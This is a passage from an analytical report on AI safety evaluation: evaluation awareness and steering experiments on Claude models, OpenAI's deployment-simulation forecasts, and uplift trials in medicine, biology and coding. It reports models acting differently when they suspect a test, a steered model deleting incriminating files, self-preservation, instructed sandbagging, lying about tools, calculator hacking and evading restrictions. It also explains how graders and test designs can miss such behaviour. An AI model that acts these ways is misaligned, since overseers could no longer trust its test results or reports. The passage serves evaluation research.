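The last column over-represents large effects, because Anthropic tried 14 directions and most of them either raised misbehaviour in the honeypots to between 1% and 5% or did not raise it. But ten random directions produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misbehaviour. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions mix recognition of a test with something closer to ethics. In one scene the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing it, which may mean that steering had weakened its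 reasoning.

Even under the most effective suppression of test recognition, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenes. So recognition seems to explain part of the newer model's improvement. An earlier training version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and some forms of suppression made it do worse than Sonnet 4 in the honeypots.

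Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2026. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and had little effect elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

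Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) edited the weights of three open models to make them more or less likely to recognise a test. It then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, each in a version that named a real institution and a version that named an obviously invented one. The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks.

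| Model | Institution | Unaltered | Steered away from awareness | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| | Invented | 70% | 53% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| | Invented | 38% | 68% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12% | 9% | 28% |
| | Invented | 21% | 15% | 40% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more when steered towards awareness of being tested, perhaps because a forged transcript for "Test University" harms nobody. Tests with obviously fake names could therefore make such models look more dangerous than they are. Qwen3 complied much more when steered away from awareness, as Sonnet 4.5 did. But Qwen3 also complied slightly more when steered towards it, so steering may have changed more than awareness. Steering did not significantly change compliance on two other sets of requests, which asked for text instead of an action.

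A direction that separates tests from real use may also have no effect on the behaviour being tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. This result is a poor guide to models that underperform without being told to.

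Comparing models does not show how recognising a test affects their behaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned testing in 42.6% of its answers and showed self-preservation in 12.7%, while DeepSeek-R1 mentioned testing in 10.1% and showed self-preservation in 51.1%. Awareness of the test could explain the gap in self-preservation, but so could many other differences between the two models.

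### From the test rate to the unaware rate

If some runs are aware and others aren't, the rate of misbehaviour in the whole test is an average of the two groups:

test rate = a × (rate in aware runs) + (1 − a) × (rate in unaware runs)

Suppose a model recognises the test in 60% of runs. It fails in 2% of all runs, but in only 0.5% of the runs where it recognises the test. In 1,000 runs there are 20 failures. Three of them occur in the 600 runs where the model recognises the test, which leaves 17 in the other 400. The failure rate in those 400 runs is 4.25%, more than twice the overall rate.

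The 4.25% rate in unaware runs may not match the rate in deployment, because aware and unaware runs can differ in other ways. A model is more likely to notice a test when the scene is extreme, so the unaware runs may contain milder temptations, and the model might misbehave more than 4.25% of the time in extreme scenes it didn't recognise as tests. The 4.25% could also be too high, if the model mostly recognises the milder scenes.

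Comparing how often a model complies when it does and doesn't mention a test can be misleading. Among the requests Abdelnabi and Salem used to build their probe, the unaltered QwQ model carried out 16% of the tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% when it didn't. They think the tasks in the second group were less harmful, which would explain the gap even if awareness didn't make the model more careful. In their later experiment, steering QwQ towards awareness made it comply more often.

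The calculation also requires identifying the aware runs, and testers usually count only those where the awareness appears in the model's output. Suppose that 200 of the 400 silent runs were also aware and failed at the same 0.5% rate. The 800 aware runs would then account for 4 failures, leaving 16 among the 200 unaware runs, a rate of 8%.

There is evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's answers even when they don't mention testing. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* reports that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards this awareness lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the share of answers with words about testing rose only from 0.8% to 5.2%. If both figures cover the same answers, most of the change happened in answers that never mentioned a test. Steering away from awareness barely changed the score, probably because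 the unsteered model rarely suspected a test.

Anthropic looked for the same thing without steering. In 1,000 replies from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the internal features linked to fake content predicted which of the replies that didn't mention a test would be misaligned, though only slightly better than chance. Anthropic couldn't run this analysis on the final version because too few of its replies were silent about the test. Evaluators who discard the runs in which a model mentions the test face the same shortage. If the model mentions it in over 80 of 100 honeypots, fewer than 20 runs remain, too few to rule out a substantial rate of misbehaviour.

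Discarding runs in which the model suspects a test can also be a mistake. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A request to delete audit records before an inspection may look like a test even in deployment. If such requests do occur there, the model will probably be suspicious of them too, so its behaviour in the test remains a reasonable guide. A company whose email addresses all end in ".example" arouses suspicion only in the test. AISI compared its test scenarios with records of agents doing real tasks to tell the two kinds of suspicion apart.

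Anthropic raised the same possibility for Opus 4.6, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, including in real use. If so, the model with this tendency suppressed is a worse guide to behaviour in deployment than the normal model.

### Three remedies

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that evaluation awareness compromises the conclusions drawn from tests unless testers address it. This slightly overstates the problem, because suppressing awareness changed nothing in the financial-crime scenes, and models will sometimes suspect a test in deployment too. But testers can't know whether awareness affects their own conclusions without checking. The survey lists three remedies: making tests more like deployment, limiting what models learn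 about evaluation in training, and suppressing awareness.

The obvious first step is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic filtered the most implausible scenarios out of its audits, and without the filter, Sonnet 4.5's test-awareness scores were about 25% higher. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* automates this work by scoring each prompt's realism with a probe, then rewriting the prompt to look more like real use without changing its meaning. On 371 role-playing prompts, this raised the average realism score by 30%.

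Rewriting a test may improve its score from the probe even if the model still recognises it, since the rewriting may remove the cues that the probe detects and leave others that the model uses. It may also make a scene more plausible by making it less tempting, in which case the new test measures something else. Realistic tests are also hard to build, because a convincing company needs many consistent documents, and giving an agent access to real systems creates the danger that Anthropic's own tests ran into. Some situations would look staged even if they were real, so a realistic test of them would arouse some suspicion.

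Orne suspected that cues influence people most when they convey an experiment's purpose without being obvious, because subjects who see exactly what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest. Nobody has shown that models react like this. If they do, making a test slightly more realistic might reduce how often models remark on being tested without reducing the distortion in their behaviour.

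The second remedy is to keep material about tests out of training. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested grew because its safety training included more scenes like those in the tests, and says that Anthropic's honeypots closely resembled scenes used in training. But developers use such scenes to teach good behaviour, and removing published research on AI evaluation from the training data would make the model less useful to people who work on the subject. An advantage of this remedy is that testers still examine the same model that customers get. However, they can't easily tell whether it has worked. A model that has never read about honeypots may still find a scenario odd, for example if the first email it reads reveals an affair, a plan to replace the model and an unlocked filing system.

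Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested works on existing tests and takes little effort once testers have access to the model's activations, which outside testers often lack. It can also make the model less capable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse at telling tests from deployment and modestly reduced its general accuracy.

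The larger problem is that no customer will use the steered model. In Knorr Cetina's terms, suppression is an intervention experiment. It shows that pushing the activations in a certain direction changes behaviour in these scenes. To treat the resulting rate as a forecast, testers would have to show that the steered model in a fake office behaves like the normal model in a real one. They would also have to choose how hard to push. Anthropic looked for the strength that had the largest effect while leaving the model coherent. This is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it does not establish which strength corresponds to real use.

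Suppression is more useful for checking a conclusion that testers already hold. If a model still behaves well under several kinds of suppression that demonstrably reduce its awareness of being tested, recognition of the test is a less plausible explanation for its good behaviour. If it behaves worse, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the honeypots, the original score depended partly on the model recognising the test, and the testers need other evidence.

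## Forecasting deployment behaviour from real conversations

Testers can replace the invented scenes with real conversations instead of altering the model. OpenAI does this by having an unreleased model answer messages that users sent to an earlier one, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts made this way with how OpenAI's models behaved after release.

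In Knorr Cetina's terms this is a representation experiment, because its conclusions depend on how closely the simulation resembles real use. But the researchers copy most of the setting from real conversations instead of inventing it, and they sample situations as Brunswik recommended. They can also check the forecast after deployment by counting what the model did.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

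Suppose ChatGPT still runs on GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will invent search results. The researchers first draw a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.

GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, using software meant to match the real product, and the conversation stops there. In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write fixed instructions for an AI grader for each category. If the grader flags 200 of 100,000 replies for invented search results, the forecast is 200 per 100,000. Unlike an attack success rate, this number needs no conversion, because the messages are already a sample of what users send.

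In the fifth step, after release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4. They check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast was. This step compares a test with actual use, whereas Chan's prediction evaluations use test results only to predict the results of other tests.

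Williams and colleagues applied the method to the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 series. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

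The sample covers only part of the use of these models. It includes conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, but leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and companies that build their own products on the models. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat. The researchers checked their forecasts on the same limited traffic, so even a perfect match would be little evidence that the forecasts are accurate for the excluded uses.

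### Which way the rates moved

The researchers compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards. These are prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic, but a higher rate for a new model might still mean the misbehaviour will become more common.

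To forecast whether a rate would rise or fall, Williams and colleagues compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. Across three releases, 13 rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model scored zero on the tests, so they forecast no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right on 8 and Challenging Prompts on 9. The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents the 92% (12 of 13) as a result for GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 changes come from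 that model. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

### How close the forecasts came

A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how common each behaviour will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows rates for GPT-5.4 in eight of the 20 categories, as cases per 100,000 replies.

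| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
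| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because the simulation predicted that lies about tools would triple. The worst failure is in the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation implied that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

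Across 60 forecasts for three models, the reported correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so even a crude forecast that each rate will stay the same as in the previous model would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.87 for the crude forecast and 0.88 for the simulation. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

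The researchers had registered a formal comparison in advance. For each category, they scored a forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

score = −[k × ln p + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and k is the observed rate, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common behaviours affect the average most. The simulation did worse on made-up facts, which almost cancelled its gain on lies about tools, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

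When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 when the change was smaller. OpenAI stresses the first result because large changes matter most for a release. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, only which forecasts differ from current rates. Of the six GPT-5.4 forecasts that differed most, four got the direction of change right, while those for made-up facts and calculator hacking got it wrong. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, which assuming no change could never provide, but they are not yet a sound basis for telling customers that a problem has gone away.

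### When the researchers made the forecasts

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance, which is true of the first version, filed on 6 March 2026, before the release. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

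The table shows how often the simulation scored better at each stage. The p-value is the chance that an average advantage at least as large as the observed one would arise if neither method were really better.

| Version | Against previous rates | p | Against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
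| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release therefore beat neither rival by a statistically significant margin. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected result against Challenging Prompts does not count as confirmation.

Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline in this comparison, because the researchers converted its scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. For instance, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

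### What the graders count

GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies behind all these rates, both before and after release. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies in both samples, the forecast can match the later count exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

False alarms matter too, because the behaviours are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one innocent reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate for five of the 20 categories. OpenAI had checked these graders for its system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Several categories also require the grader to check whether the model's written reasoning treated a statement as false. If later models' reasoning stops showing this, the graders will find fewer lies both before and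 after release, and the forecasts will still look accurate.

There is less evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and they already knew about it. They found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and they conclude that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample, which they didn't test.

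### Why the worst forecasts failed

A forecast can fail because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release. They first had the model write new replies, in simulation, to messages from its own users. Any difference from the actual rate had to come from the simulated environment, because the conversations were real. To isolate the effect of the change in conversations, they then compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations with those on GPT-5.2's.

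Suppose a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies in the old conversations, 12 times in the new ones, and 30 times in actual use. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3. If the actual rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled, and the forecast would have matched the actual rate despite both.

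The environment caused the largest errors. If the researchers had reproduced it perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. In terms of the transport formula, they had the mix of situations roughly right, but the system didn't behave the same way within each type of situation as it did in deployment. They attribute this mainly to the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but only another forecast made before a release would show how much the fix helps.

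This comparison also partly addresses the concern that users can't react to the new model because the simulation produces only one reply at a time. GPT-5.4's own conversations include such reactions, and using those conversations instead of GPT-5.2's changed the rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. In early experiments, simulating several turns also didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same chatbot, released a few months apart. A sudden jump in capability might change what people ask for, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold in that case. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers had drawn GPT-5.2's conversations from a period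 ending on 31 January, almost six weeks before the period they were forecasting. They now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

### Whether the model could tell

Using real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness. To measure this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue conversations from its own users. They compared the results with real use and with six groups of conventional tests, which covered scheming, cheating, programming, mathematics and research questions. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts.

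| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader classes the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning says its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The readers seem to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations they mistook for tests, the user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. If the model behaves differently in such conversations, it will do so after release too, and the simulation should include the effect.

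Models were slightly less suspicious in the simulation than in real use. A reply to the forum post suggests this is because models become suspicious when tools return errors or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, the lower figure is another sign that the simulation wasn't quite realistic.

In an actual forecast, the model continues a conversation that another model began, and it might notice the change of style. The evidence is limited but reassuring. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned a test in its reasoning 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in actual use.

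Using real conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognise, even if they aren't sampled at random. OpenAI says that many of its conventional tests also use messages from real traffic and so don't have the problem of being recognised. A developer could therefore make a stress test harder to recognise by building it from difficult real conversations, but its failure rate still wouldn't be a forecast of the rate in deployment.

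### Simulating what the tools return

A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation, but a coding agent may use hundreds of tools in a single task, and what it does next depends on what they return. The files the agent worked on may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems would risk the harm the test is supposed to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, redid the final part of each task. Whenever it called a tool, GPT-5.4 simulated the result. The simulator could look up what had happened in the original task, run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and search a database of past tool results. It also had read-only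 access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same final stretch and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the model that judged it. Even so, a more capable judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

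They also had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks with simulated tools, and it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. This was an easier test than a forecast, because an agent repeating its own work will often make the same tool calls and can get the same results. A new model may take a different path, where the original record is less useful and the simulator has to make up more of the results. This problem is greatest when the new model behaves least like the old one, which is also when a developer most needs the forecast. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 misbehaved after release.

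OpenAI still uses the method. Transformer reports that many of the company's observations about GPT-5.6 Sol came from deployment simulation, including the finding that the model lied to users and got around restrictions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. System cards are published when the model is released, so these figures are forecasts that nobody has yet been able to compare with actual use.

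### A public substitute for private conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study, because the conversations are private. No other developer or independent group is known to have replicated it since June 2026. Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations come from people who agreed to have them published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

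Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, which were two or three years old. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a modest result, but a good one for conversations that old.

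*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post on WildChat, added two more OpenAI models. Forecasts from WildChat correlated with actual rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in use, although the models in the original conversations had never done it. The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. This is not surprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% are only a greeting.

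Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations, using GPT-5.4 to classify each reply as misaligned or not. Eleven of those models also appear in a ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of shared models in the same order.

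This could mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model would behave when more is at stake. It could also mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up or refusing too often. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also worry that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The agreement is also only between two tests, so other companies would have to compare WildChat forecasts with their own private data to learn whether the forecasts work for their models.

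### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a developer identifies the riskiest 1% of conversations, simulates a million of them and finds five catastrophic failures. The failure rate within the risky group is five per million, which adds five per hundred million to the overall rate. The overall estimate depends on how well the developer sorted the conversations, because the simulations don't measure failures in the other 99%.

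Another approach needs fewer samples to measure a small probability. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, starts from a version of the model with less safety training, in which the harmful behaviour is common, and extrapolates to the normal version. They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. If the same reduction were possible with OpenAI's models, the limit would move from one in 200,000 to about one in six million.

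Neither approach helps with failures that depend on a new ability, such as moving money between bank accounts, if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing tests aimed at such risks, and OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a supplement to red-teaming.

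## From model output to effects on people

Even a perfect forecast of a model's replies would not show how they affect the people who read them. Someone may reject a chatbot's correct diagnosis, or the chatbot may miss the illness because the person left out an important symptom. Researchers have run randomised studies of uplift in medicine, biology and software, where models also take conventional tests, so researchers can compare test scores with outcomes.

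### Medical advice

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms at home and say what might be wrong and what they should do, such as call a doctor or go to hospital. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

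When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. When people used the same models, fewer than 34.5% of their answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. They chose the right action no more often than the control group. According to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by one of the researchers, people using the models were less likely than the control group to name the right condition.

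The comparison with the control group matters more than the drop from 95% to 34% in identifying the condition. If people without a chatbot had been right only 10% of the time, 34% would have been a large improvement. For someone with a bleed on the brain, getting to hospital also matters more than identifying the condition, and the drop for choosing the right course of action was much smaller, at about 12 points.

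In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues used data from the trial to work out where the accuracy was lost. They started with the original test and made it more like real use one step at a time.

| What the score measures | Correct condition | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | |
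| Model's answer to one message written by a patient | 83% | 12 |
| Model's performance in a back-and-forth conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The person's own answer afterwards | 34% | 30 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could account for about half of the gap, because the first two drops are visible in the text of conversations. The other half depends on what people do with the advice, which only a study with people can measure. The researchers caution that the size of each drop depends on the order of the steps, and that the numbers may not generalise. The 30 points are also what was left over, so they could include unidentified causes.

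The conversations suggest some of the causes. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that in the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information in return. Small changes in wording, such as whether a headache developed "suddenly", could change a model's answer dramatically. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, adds that the chatbot often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but by the end the person no longer considered it a real possibility.

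A cheaper approach is to have another language model play the patient. But the chatbots did much better with simulated patients than with real ones, and Bean and colleagues found that neither simulated patients nor multiple-choice tests predicted where real conversations would fail. OpenAI's deployment simulation would avoid part of this problem because real users wrote the messages. However, it stops at the model's reply, so it too would miss the last 30 points.

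People with more medical knowledge may lose less of a model's accuracy when they use its output. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. A medical student probably knows which symptoms to mention and can tell whether a suggested diagnosis fits them. In Cartwright's terms, this knowledge is a support factor that most of the public lacks. But the two trials also used different cases and models, so comparing them doesn't prove that medical training caused the difference in results.

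Experienced professionals do not necessarily benefit from using a model either. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Abaluck and others in which health workers used a language model while deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions and liked the notes they wrote with the model's help, but they became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. Evaluators who had asked only for the workers' opinions would have judged the system a success.

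All three models in the Oxford trial are now old. The Gavi article says that studies of newer versions show the same problems, but gives no figures. OpenAI disputes one such study, of its product ChatGPT Health, on the grounds that it tested single responses, whereas people are meant to ask follow-up questions and supply more context (Advisory Board, 2026). This is a fair criticism of that test, but the Oxford participants could do both, and accuracy was lower in conversations than in single replies. A newer model might do better by asking for missing symptoms itself, but another trial would have to measure whether its users then made better decisions.

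### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers worry that a model could help someone without training make a dangerous virus. Models now outscore experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but making a virus also requires keeping cells alive and handling tiny amounts of liquid accurately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to models helps novices do this physical work.

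The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their goals included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests.

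Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

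On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed at such a task on their own, the best guess is that about 14% would succeed with a language model, with a plausible range of about 7% to 26%.

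The abstract's conclusion that models "did not substantially increase" completion therefore accurately describes what happened, but it doesn't establish that the models made no difference. For a decision about dangerous help, the upper end of the interval matters more than the middle.

Written biology tests leave out bench work such as sterile technique, which people may learn better by watching a procedure than by reading about it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The tests also tend to use questions that experts wrote in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

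The models' errors also contributed to the gap. In the DNA assembly task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without them, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Some written tests cover such questions, so part of the problem may be that participants could not get the models to perform as well as on those tests.

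Newer models seem most likely to change this part of the result. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026, so nobody knows how much this improvement would help a novice doing lab work. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. As with elicited capability, a group with better tools and more skill at prompting might get more out of the same models.

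### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In METR's first trial on programming, 16 experienced open-source developers (programmers who work on software whose code is public) listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. As Fortune reports, the developers expected AI to speed them up, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The result surprised many people because the best models of the time completed 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. That score counts tasks the model finished without help. It doesn't include the time a developer spends explaining the problem, waiting for the model and correcting its work, or compare the model with a developer who already knows the project well.

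METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results METR (2026) published for both trials. A negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

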